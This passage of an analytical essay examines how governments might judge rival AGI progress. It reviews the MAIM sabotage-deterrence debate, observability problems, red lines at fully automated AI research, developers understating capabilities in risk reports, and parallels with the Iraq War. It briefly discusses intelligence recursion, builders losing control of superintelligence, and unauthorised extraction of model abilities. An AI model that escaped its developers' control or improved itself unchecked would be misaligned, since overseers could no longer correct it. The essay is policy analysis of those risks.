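Transformer compares the claim with the Chinese government's published plans. China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for the technology, concentrates on spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 mentions AGI, but only promises to "explore development paths" towards it. The Chinese term is also looser than the English one, and a more direct translation would be "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Beijing also had not tried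 to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI by scaling up models would require.

The article argues against the race story, but part of its evidence is as open to question as the claims it disputes. Official plans are declarations too, and a government with a secret AGI project would hardly mention it in one. Transformer also reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, though it notes that they invest a fraction of what Western companies do.

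The most balanced reading of China's policy is *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington policy institute. It considers four interpretations and concludes that the truth is a "messy and still-developing mix" of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, and Stokes thinks it may never be. He still recommends simulating when and how Washington might act to halt a Chinese AGI effort, and wants the US to be ready to steal the technology if China gets there first.

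Computing power is evidence of a country's AI ambitions that does not depend on anyone's statements. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, which estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more power for the same work. A country in an all-out race to AGI would probably want to concentrate its chips, but China's biggest sites are still small by American standards.

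This is good evidence about capacity, but it compares only two sites and doesn't settle what Chinese developers can do. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) argues that Chinese companies have made up for part of their shortage through *adversarial distillation*, the extraction of American models' abilities through unauthorised access. It also considers China's most advanced systems a growing threat to American security whoever is ahead, so a country's AI can worry its rivals even if the country is well short of a race to AGI.

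The evidence for Helberg's claim was thin in 2024. The claim is closer to the truth now, though the evidence still does not support an all-out race. The claim itself may have contributed to this change, since a Chinese official who read that Congress was being urged to start a Manhattan Project had a new reason to take AGI seriously.

### What developers leave out

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read and in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's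 own leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

The published sentence was Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false. But a regulator or a competitor would have read it as reassurance, and only someone with the private report could tell how close to the line the company thought it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

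A developer can also understate its progress because it does not know how far it has got. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up.

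Tests have a similar weakness when models outgrow them. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The best public models managed about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the figure at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks and warned that these abilities were becoming harder to measure. If an evaluator runs out of hard tasks, its scores will understate progress.

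The largest gap may be between the models companies sell and the ones they keep to themselves. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many of their employees no longer believe anyone can release the strongest ones safely.

One reason to be careful with such reports is that calling a product too powerful to sell is a good way to advertise it. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse. Many researchers mocked the decision, and by the time OpenAI released the model that November, it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Another reason is that the Axios account relies largely on insiders, and outsiders cannot test a model that its owner will not share. Even METR, which saw performance data on unreleased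 Anthropic models, did not have unrestricted access to them.

Companies have kept strong models back before, and more than once outsiders have later seen what they could do. In June 2026 Trump issued an order on AI and cybersecurity in response to Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's 5.5 Cyber. Foley's *What the New Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity Means* (2026) describes both models as then in limited testing and not open to the public. A month earlier OpenAI had used an internal model to settle a famous mathematical problem. An observer who judges a company by its public products will therefore usually underestimate its abilities, and will not know by how much.

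### Claims that sceptics dismissed

Before that mathematical result, in October 2025, OpenAI executive Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a public list of the problems, explained that the model had found solutions in existing papers he had not known about. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis called the episode embarrassing, and it gave people who thought AI companies exaggerated another example.

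Seven months later OpenAI announced that its internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. This time the claim was correct. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Because the same company had made both announcements and the boasts were similar, an observer could reasonably have discounted the second on the basis of the first, and so missed a real advance.

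Many more results followed. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the releases in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a count posted on the forum LessWrong in December, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been solved in six months, more than mathematicians had solved between 1992 and 2025. In 2024, a forecast of such progress would have sounded like marketing.

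Forecasts with dates are harder to score. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Six months later this was untrue of the software industry as a whole, as critics pointed out. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Amodei was wrong about the date, but he was much more accurate about the direction than the people who mocked him.

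A correct dismissal can also go out of date. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Humans could solve every environment, while the best models scored under 1 per cent. Eight months later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to the company's models. An intelligence agency that reported in March that AI could not do this would have been right, but its report would have been dangerously misleading by the end of the year.

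The record shows that when a technology is improving this quickly, a source's past exaggerations are a poor guide to whether its next claim is true. It does not show that hype usually comes true, and the sceptics could point to many real exaggerations.

### What a declaration is evidence of

How much a declaration should change an observer's mind depends on who else would have made it. An announcement is informative if developers close to a dangerous capability announce it far more often than developers who are nowhere near it, and uninformative if everybody announces it. If the leaders tend to keep quiet while the laggards advertise, an announcement is mild evidence against the capability.

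Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival is close. The table shows how the analyst should revise that estimate if the rival declares that it is close, or if it says nothing.

| How often developers declare it | Belief after a declaration | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of those who are close, 60% of those who are not | 27% | 6% |
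| 60% of both | 20% | 20% |
| 40% of those who are close, 60% of those who are not | 14% | 27% |

None of these declarations changes an analyst's estimate much, and the analyst cannot be sure which row applies. Leading AI companies want customers and investors to know that they are ahead, which suggests the first row. But they also redact their best evidence and keep their strongest models in-house, and a government that feared sabotage would have even more reason to hide its progress, which suggests the last row. The analyst therefore has little reason to be reassured by silence or alarmed by a loud declaration.

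A declaration is more useful when the speaker has something to lose by making a false one. Trump had almost nothing to lose by changing a word on government websites, so the "Super Intelligence" order is evidence of what he wants people to feel about AI. Statements in an S-1 carry more weight because the company can be sued over them, though those about the future carry less. A proof or a downloadable model is stronger evidence still, because experts who examine it will soon expose a false claim about it.

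A declaration is usually better evidence of intent than of capability, but only when speakers are describing their own plans. Stargate's partners wrote that they intended to build, and they have been building. Helberg and Altman described China's intentions, and their statements were better evidence of what Washington was ready to believe than of what China planned. An analyst would have learned more about China by counting the chips at Horinger.

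## Threats to disable a rival's AI project, and how its progress would be known

Chip counts matter much more to a government that is deciding whether to attack the buildings that hold the chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers are heading for such decisions. Dan Hendrycks directs the American research organisation Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect rivals to answer any state's bid for "unilateral AI dominance" with "preventive sabotage". They named the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear powers.

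### Why a bid for dominance would invite sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if only one state had a superintelligence, it could design weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too. Rivals would therefore have reason to stop the project whether or not they expected its builders to keep control.

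They worry most about an *intelligence recursion*, meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems. Today AI assists human researchers, but a developer that no longer needed them might improve its models so fast that a lead of a few months became permanent.

A state that wants to stop a rival's AI project can start with spying, then move to covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, and finally strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this *escalation ladder* known in advance. A rival would then know which actions would bring a response, and would be less likely to mistake a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war.

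The threat also gives states leverage to demand transparency. Hendrycks and colleagues propose checking where advanced chips are and having AI systems inspect data centres. These systems could report whether a site was building a forbidden model and reveal nothing else. Both measures would help a state to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest building large data centres far from towns, so that an attack would endanger fewer civilians.

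Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats the argument as a forecast that frightened governments will use force against rivals' AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues also mean it as advice about how to manage the danger. Even if the forecast is right, the advice could be bad, because openly preparing for sabotage might make mistaken attacks more likely.

*Superintelligence Strategy* says that a state can expect rivals to disable its AI project if any one of them believes it poses an unacceptable risk. Rivals may therefore attack a harmless project because they have misjudged it, or leave a dangerous one alone because they haven't noticed it. Good behaviour protects a state only if its rivals can see it.

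The risk of a mistaken attack is greater if any rival can decide to attack on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each rival has a 5 per cent chance in a given year of wrongly deciding that a harmless project is intolerable. If five rivals judge separately, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Rivals that share intelligence would tend to make the same mistakes together, so the chance would be between 5 and 23 per cent. In practice, the project's safety would depend on the most easily alarmed state able to attack it. As the theory of preventive attack predicts, a state that expected total defeat might be alarmed by very little.

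### What a rival can see

In August 2025 Jason Ross Arnold accepted much of this reasoning but doubted that states could observe one another well enough to act on it. His essay, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, appeared in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits.

Outsiders can most easily measure chips, computing power and data centres. Arnold thinks these are unreliable signs of progress, because better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter just as much. He cites DeepSeek, whose R1 model needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, which suggests the intelligence agencies had given them little warning.

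Hardware is still useful evidence, mainly that a country is not close to an intelligence recursion. A fleet of AI researchers needs a great many chips to run on, so a country that plainly lacks them is unlikely to be close, but one that has them may be using them for almost anything. DeepSeek's example also means analysts cannot be sure how many chips are enough, and the number will probably fall.

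Progress may also come too suddenly for anyone to detect in time. Arnold refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "fast takeoff", in which an AI system becomes superintelligent within minutes, hours or days. A government that suspected its rival was close to superintelligence could wait for better information or attack at once. If it thought waiting would let the rival dominate it permanently, it might well choose to risk war. The rival could work this out and would then have a reason to strike first, so a war could start even if both states wanted to avoid one.

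The work is also widely dispersed. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several sites, and Europe has others, such as Mistral in France. Arnold thinks that China has the easier task, because security at Western laboratories is lax and foreigners find it much harder to infiltrate Chinese ones. But American analysts can download and test the many models that Chinese companies publish. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted verification will help in the far future, when AI development may need fewer computers in one place. Arnold objects that these tools do not yet exist and might arrive after the decisive moment.

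Better spying is a risky way to learn how far an AI project has progressed. An agent sent into a laboratory to judge its progress looks just like one sent to steal its methods, and the laboratory's government would have good reason to assume theft. That government might also release false information to make its project seem less advanced, since this would protect it from sabotage. If the rival discovered the deception, it would trust true reports less too.

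Arnold gives an example of each kind of error. In a false positive, American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was actually preparing a national cloud-computing service. If the United States then attacked, China might retaliate. In a false negative, American agencies would fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory had adopted a powerful new model design, and China would reach superintelligence first.

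Arnold wants states to follow more indicators, including talent and energy, and to set clear thresholds for action. This would make it harder to miss a breakthrough, but an analyst who watches twenty indicators will nearly always find one that looks alarming. The agencies would also need a rule for weighing the indicators together, which he does not offer.

### When to act

Even a government that could see clearly into its rival's laboratories would have to decide when to attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published by the American research institute RAND, that there is no obvious threshold. Progress toward superintelligence may come in many small improvements, none of which clearly separates safety from danger. At every step, one official could argue that the danger had not quite arrived, and another could argue just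 as reasonably that it was already too late.

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* later repeated the group's warning that each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia". The group feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which both sides would threaten to start a war over ambiguous conditions.

Rehman and colleagues also doubted that the threat would work. They thought it was not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack could probably prevent it, which gives a threatened state a reason to hurry. They also pointed out that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having a rival destroy it, so a threatened state might as well continue.

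Whether this last objection succeeds depends on what the threat covers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fully automated AI research is worth 100 to a state, slower research under human direction is worth 60, and stopping is worth nothing. Any project under threat has a 50 per cent chance of being sabotaged, which would leave the state with nothing.

| What rivals threaten to sabotage | Value of full automation | Value of slower research | Value of stopping | Best choice |
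|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 60 | 0 | Full automation |
| Every advanced project | 50 | 30 | 0 | Full automation |
| Only full automation | 50 | 60 | 0 | Slower research |
| Only full automation, but they also sabotage slower research by mistake 20% of the time | 50 | 48 | 0 | Full automation |

A threat against all advanced AI changes nothing, as Rehman and colleagues feared, because it leaves the state no safe way to continue. A threat against full automation alone works, but only while rivals can tell fully automated research from slower research. If they mistakenly sabotage permitted work a fifth of the time, the state gains by automating. A more certain threat could still deter the state despite more mistakes. If full automation brought sabotage 80 per cent of the time, it would be worth only 20, and the state would still prefer slower research. The example leaves out any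 wider war that might follow, which could deter both sides. It does suggest that mistaken sabotage weakens deterrence as well as harming its victims.

### The reply to the critics

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered these objections that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Their broadest reply is that the critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from racing towards superintelligence. A state that sees its rival about to gain overwhelming power will consider sabotage even if nobody has proposed a theory of it. Poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would then push it towards acting early or by mistake. Russia, for example, has a weak AI industry and might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

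Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that a rival threatening its project is defending itself. They expect international norms to shift toward this view as governments understand the stakes.

They are right that the observation problem does not depend on MAIM, because governments already spy on one another's laboratories and would worry about what they found. But their case also assumes that governments see a rival's progress towards superintelligence as a threat to their survival. Three other critics, Peter Wildeford, Oscar Delaney and David Abecassis, doubted that states would have the foresight to see it that way. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that security agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, and that Chinese analysts are surely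 as alert as American ones.

Mazarr saw little sign of such fear when he wrote. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, and by most accounts Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. A government that adopted MAIM as its policy would teach its own officials to see a rival's data centres as a mortal danger. The claim of self-defence is also sound only if the rival is seeking dominance, and an attacker with poor intelligence would not know whether it was.

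Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM would make an already dangerous situation more stable. Governments would discuss their red lines, respond in steps, and eventually agree to inspections, whereas a frightened state might otherwise jump straight to a major attack. Hendrycks and Khoja see this as the most likely route to cooperation, since no wary state would agree to halt its AI development unless it could detect and stop cheating. They hope MAIM would hold for some years while states worked out a system they could verify, but do not claim it would last forever.

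They argue that disabling a project is feasible because the most advanced AI development depends on data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They add that security at most laboratories is remarkably lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. This is a fair answer if the aim is to delay one large project, but a weaker one if the aim is to stop a whole country, since its scientists would keep their knowledge and other companies would carry on. Data centres can certainly be attacked by military force. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though as part of a wider conflict with the United States and not to stop an AI project.

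MAIM's proponents also say that it does not have to stop a determined state to be useful. They argue that the state would have to spend money on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and that if it ignored requests for talks and several limited acts of sabotage, its rivals would have much better evidence that it meant to dominate them. But a state with a harmless project might also protect it after an attack and refuse to talk to the attackers, out of anger or fear of further sabotage. A rival that took this as proof of hostile intent would be drawing a conclusion from a reaction it had provoked.

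#### Red lines

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does have a usable red line, and would draw it at an intelligence recursion. They think a state would clearly be justified in disrupting a rival's project if a huge fleet of AI systems there were designing the next generation of AI without human researchers. They concede that a threshold such as "AGI" is too vague to influence anyone. People disagree about what AGI is, so a state could not tell whether its next model would cross the line.

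Participants in a January workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) took a similar view. They thought definitions based on benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risk, and preferred to look at what systems could do, such as automate substantial portions of research or work alone for long periods. A laboratory would meet their test much earlier, since it can automate a substantial portion of its research long before it automates all of it.

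A red line at automated research covers an activity that developers can choose to avoid, and it leaves most uses of AI alone. But that activity is very hard to see from outside. Even METR, with weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate how much the company's research had sped up. A rival government could not tell from satellite pictures of a building whether the chips inside were being used to serve customers or to design a successor model. It would need a well-placed spy, stolen records or an inspection.

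Abecassis also argued that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic built up over about a year, which is closer to those projections, though people were still directing the research. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if the line proves too close to the danger, the same inspections could help enforce an earlier one.

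They also dispute the idea that a red line must be exact. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested them by shutting down the American power grid. Courts enforce laws that require people to act "reasonably", which is also inexact. Governments could likewise begin with a loosely drawn line and make it clearer by discussing particular developments. Washington and Beijing have begun to talk. Their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and then told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

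The comparison with the power grid is flawed because everyone can see when a grid fails, and a state knows whether it has attacked one. A laboratory that gradually hands more of its research to AI may not know in which month the work became fully automatic, and its rivals will know less.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that if talking fails, "early escalations themselves act as a message" that a state has crossed a line. A small act of sabotage would warn the state before anyone resorted to a large one. But they also say that MAIM does not require the victim to know who attacked it, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state whatever its source. These claims are hard to reconcile, because the target of a warning needs to know who sent it and what it is about. Engineers might blame an unexplained failure on faulty equipment, and a government that did suspect sabotage could blame the wrong country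 or misunderstand which activity had caused offence. An early escalation would work much better as a message if the attacker privately admitted to it, but that would raise the risk of retaliation.

### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China instead promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", and earlier in some fields than in others. Scientists would still have to test discoveries, and factories would still have to make new products. If he is right, no state would ever be one step from absolute power, and no single moment would justify a war.

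Mazarr calls his alternative *Resilient Equilibrium*. Besides the promise of restraint, it would have the United States gather much better intelligence on AI abroad, keep investing so that it does not fall far behind, and prepare its society for accidents, terrorism and cyberattacks. The United States would also disperse, conceal and defend its own AI systems so that no attack could destroy them all. Mazarr thinks MAIM misreads the Cold War, when neither side could hope to gain by striking first because the other could still hit back.

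Under this plan, evidence that a rival was close to superintelligence would be a reason to invest more, seek reassurance and strengthen defences, but not to attack. States would act against another state once they had evidence that it had used AI to attack, and they would gather intelligence partly to identify the attacker. This standard is much less prone to false positives, because an attack leaves traces that a suspected ambition does not.

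The weakness of promising restraint is that a state could miss a real threat. Mazarr concedes that his argument could change if a single, profound threshold appeared. If a rival gained a decisive advantage in one leap, a state that had promised restraint would learn of it too late. The rapid growth in METR's time horizons makes such a leap harder to dismiss, though so far the growth looks like a steep trend that outsiders can follow.

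The two plans also differ on whether states should disperse and protect their data centres. Mazarr wants them to, so that neither side fears a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues discourage it because a rival could see it as a drastic escalation. If one side followed Mazarr and the other followed MAIM, a defensive measure could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Concealment also makes it harder for each side to know what the other is doing, and both plans require that knowledge.

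In April 2026 Karl Mueller, one of Mazarr's co-authors, developed a related approach for RAND in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). The strategy aims to let the United States survive the transition to AGI whatever course it takes, by making the US AI industry harder to disrupt and by preparing counters to an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. It does not aim to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

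Under Rideout, a particular military capability would call for a countermeasure. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review, describes a proposed intelligence centre that would watch for destabilising uses of AI and warn of new military threats. The reviewer sees a contradiction, because RAND's researchers doubt that anyone can detect the approach of AGI but assume that an agency can detect dangerous uses of it early enough.

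The two tasks differ enough to partly defend the plan. A state that designs a new drone or missile defence has to build and test it, often in the open. But it can develop a cyberweapon entirely inside a data centre, where spies would find it as hard to detect as a recursion. In either case, rideout has the advantage that a mistaken warning leads to an unnecessary defence rather than an unnecessary attack. The reviewer's stronger objection is that if AI began improving itself very quickly, a state could ride out the early stages and still find that its countermeasures were always too late.

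### Deciding in advance what evidence would be enough

Jacob Stokes's August 2026 report for CNAS leaves open the option of intervening against a Chinese AI project. Stokes recommends that the United States find a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the most advanced systems' performance against key thresholds. He also recommends that officials hold an exercise to rehearse the decision to intervene. Stokes does not assume that either country would gain geopolitical dominance merely by building AGI, since it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, military power or influence.

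He does not say what evidence should trigger intervention, partly because the evidence may never be clear. He divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, or both have it. But he warns that these phases may blur if AGI's emergence is "neither discrete nor observable". At an event a week after the report came out, he said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. It is sensible to do this early, because a government that sets its standard of proof before a crisis will find it harder to lower that standard during one.

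Tracking both inputs and performance is better than tracking either alone, because chip counts don't measure how well a country uses its chips, and tests of published models don't cover the models a company keeps to itself. If computing power rose sharply while published models stopped improving, that would be a reason to look for hidden models, though it would not show what those models could do.

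RAND has already run exercises that resemble the one Stokes proposes. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which players advised a simulated national security adviser during a crisis over AGI. The players had to judge whether the technical claims behind a Chinese programme were true, and their advice depended on how much time they thought they had. A government might doubt a rival's claim but feel it had no time to check. An exercise could reveal how often players attack for that reason.

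The reception of Stokes's report also shows how easily a discussion of sabotage can sound like a threat. He wrote that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltration or cyberattack, and thought that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He also discussed strikes on data centres, which could lead to general war. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reduced this to a plan to "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens". Wilkins also said that the report assumed AGI was inevitable, though Stokes had declined to judge whether it would emerge and had asked readers to suppose that it had or soon would. A Chinese analyst who read only the news story would think that American policy had moved much closer to war than it had.

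## What carries over from Iraq to AI, and what does not

An official who took a rival's words at face value could use them to build a case for sabotage:

1. The rival declares that it is building superintelligence, which shows that it intends to.
2. AI is improving so fast that the capability may soon follow.
3. If the rival gets there first, nobody may be able to stop it, so waiting may be fatal.
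4. Its opponents should therefore threaten its AI project now.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't make this argument. They would threaten a project for what it was doing, specifically for running AI research without people. But Cheney made much the same argument against Iraq in August 2002, with Saddam's record in place of a declaration, and each step of it sounds reasonable on its own.

### Testing the four steps

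The first step was probably true of Iraq. Saddam denied having forbidden weapons, but the Iraq Survey Group concluded that he still wanted them. Even so, the invasion was a mistake, because the American government was wrong about what he had.

AI developers do announce their plans, and an announcement is fair evidence of what the speaker wants, but others can alter it when they relay it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and announced that both sides would use Trump's new term, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue"; ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two statements side by side. A reader of only the White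 House's version might conclude that Beijing had publicly committed itself to superintelligence.

The second step was weakest for nuclear weapons, the Iraqi weapons that mattered most, because the agencies thought Iraq was probably years away from having one. The step is much stronger for AI, where the best score on one reasoning test rose from under 1 per cent to 70 per cent in eight months of 2026. Whatever a developer announces, it still needs a great many chips to keep up with that pace.

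The political scientist Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, disputes the third step. He argues that AGI would not let a country safely attack a nuclear power, since nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and even one that got through could do intolerable damage. In conventional war he expects opponents to adapt, as both sides in Ukraine have answered drones with jammers and nets. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 could have ended with its army encircled, and an AGI could choose the plan with the best odds but could not remove the risk. He thinks AGI would be most dangerous in cyberwar, but even there it could not reliably reach systems cut off from outside networks. Weisiger thinks preventive war over AGI should be unlikely unless leaders believe exaggerated accounts of its power.

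This is a good answer to the fear that the first country with AGI would quickly conquer the others. It is less convincing about superintelligence, which might find hidden missiles and so make his main premise false. He also leaves out the danger that the builders lose control. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, regard that as the default outcome and think it would probably kill everyone, in which case a rival's nuclear weapons would protect nobody. But that danger applies to every such project, including one's own government's, so it is a much better argument for the international halt that Barnett and Scher want than for one competitor threatening another.

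The fourth step doesn't follow even if the other three are true, because a threat works only if the target can escape it by complying. Pauly compares a target with no way out to the fool in *King Lear*, who expects a whipping whether he lies, tells the truth or keeps quiet, and so feels free to say anything. A threat against declared ambition would put a rival in nearly that position, because if it withdrew the declaration, its opponents would suspect that the project had gone secret. Developers would most likely stop announcing their plans, and analysts would lose a source of evidence.

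### Likenesses

American analysts missed Iraq's weapons programmes before 1991 and spent the next decade expecting hidden ones. DeepSeek's R1 model similarly surprised officials in January 2025, and since then AI companies have shown more than once that their unreleased models were ahead of their public ones. It's now reasonable to assume that a leading laboratory has something it isn't showing. It was just as reasonable to assume that about Iraq in 1995, but analysts kept assuming it after the facts that had justified it changed.

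An AI developer would also find it hard to prove a negative, probably harder than Iraq did. Iraq could at least dig up fragments of the bombs it had destroyed in 1991, but a trained model is a file, and deleting it leaves no fragments. If a rival demanded proof that a company had no secret model, or that people still directed its research, the company could open all its records and the rival could still suspect it of hiding the important ones.

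Almost everything in an AI data centre has several uses. Iraq's aluminium tubes could at least be matched to a known rocket, but measuring a chip doesn't reveal what its owner plans to do with it. Low chip orders are also ambiguous. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it is allowed to buy, while it built its own, and that it was "probably many years behind". The evidence on Chinese data centres mostly supports him, but a more suspicious official could conclude from the same low orders that China no longer needs American chips.

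### Differences

Iraq denied having weapons, and its accusers made the exaggerated claims. In AI, a suspected developer may itself exaggerate to impress investors or voters, which is a new way for a false alarm to start. But a developer that has exaggerated has less to fear from telling the truth than Saddam's officials did. They risked trial for testing biological agents on prisoners, whereas a company that corrects a boast risks embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit. It would do best to correct the boast early, because a correction made after a threat would look like concealment.

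Foreign analysts can download many Chinese models and buy access to American ones, so they can establish a developer's minimum capabilities more reliably than analysts could establish Iraq's after 1998. They cannot establish a maximum, because companies keep their strongest models internal.

They can also see large data centres, though not the algorithms that run there. Barnett and Scher think that mutual threats of sabotage can keep the peace only while governments can see one another's projects clearly and are able to disrupt them. Both conditions are probably met today because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change. Laboratories would also need an odd level of security, strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to look in and interfere.

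Iraq's weakness was partly why it became a target. China could answer an attack with nuclear weapons, so an American government would need very strong evidence before it bombed a Chinese data centre. Covert sabotage is much less risky, because it may kill nobody and the attacker can deny it. A mistaken act of sabotage therefore does less harm, but a government will also make that mistake more readily.

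In the earlier invented example, a rival that became armed caused a loss of 100 and an attack caused a loss of 20, so attacking was better than doing nothing once suspicion passed 20 per cent. If sabotage causes a loss of only 2, a suspicion of 3 per cent is enough to justify it, and 97 of every 100 acts at that level of suspicion will damage a harmless project. But if one act of sabotage in a hundred leads to a war that causes a loss of 1,000, the average loss rises by 10, to 12, and sabotage is worthwhile only above 12 per cent. Officials who overlooked the risk of war, much as Washington neglected the cost of occupying Iraq, would act on a sixth of the suspicion they should require.

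### A shock and a ready plan

Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, draws a different lesson, about who gets to decide. Before the September 2001 attacks, he writes, several factions in Bush's government competed over foreign policy. One, which included Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, wanted to use American power to remove hostile regimes. Colin Powell's State Department was more cautious, and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, was mostly concerned with Russia and China. The attacks made the first faction dominant because they seemed to confirm its worldview, although Iraq had not carried them out. Ordinary Americans weren't demanding an invasion of Iraq until the administration began to argue for one.

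Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who says he is no expert on the war, expects that an AI disaster well short of extinction could have a similar effect. For example, a terrible case of misuse might empower people who worry mainly about an intelligence explosion, and they might choose bad policies or carry out policies badly.

His account fits Stieb's suggestion that fear after the attacks explains the timing of the war. But it makes removing Saddam sound more like one faction's idea than it was, since Congress had made regime change official policy in 1998. A reader who replied to Shlegeris wanted people to put effort into clear plans for governing AI after a disaster. Having a plan does not guarantee that anyone will use it, and the fate of the State Department's plans for post-war Iraq also came up in the replies as something to avoid repeating.

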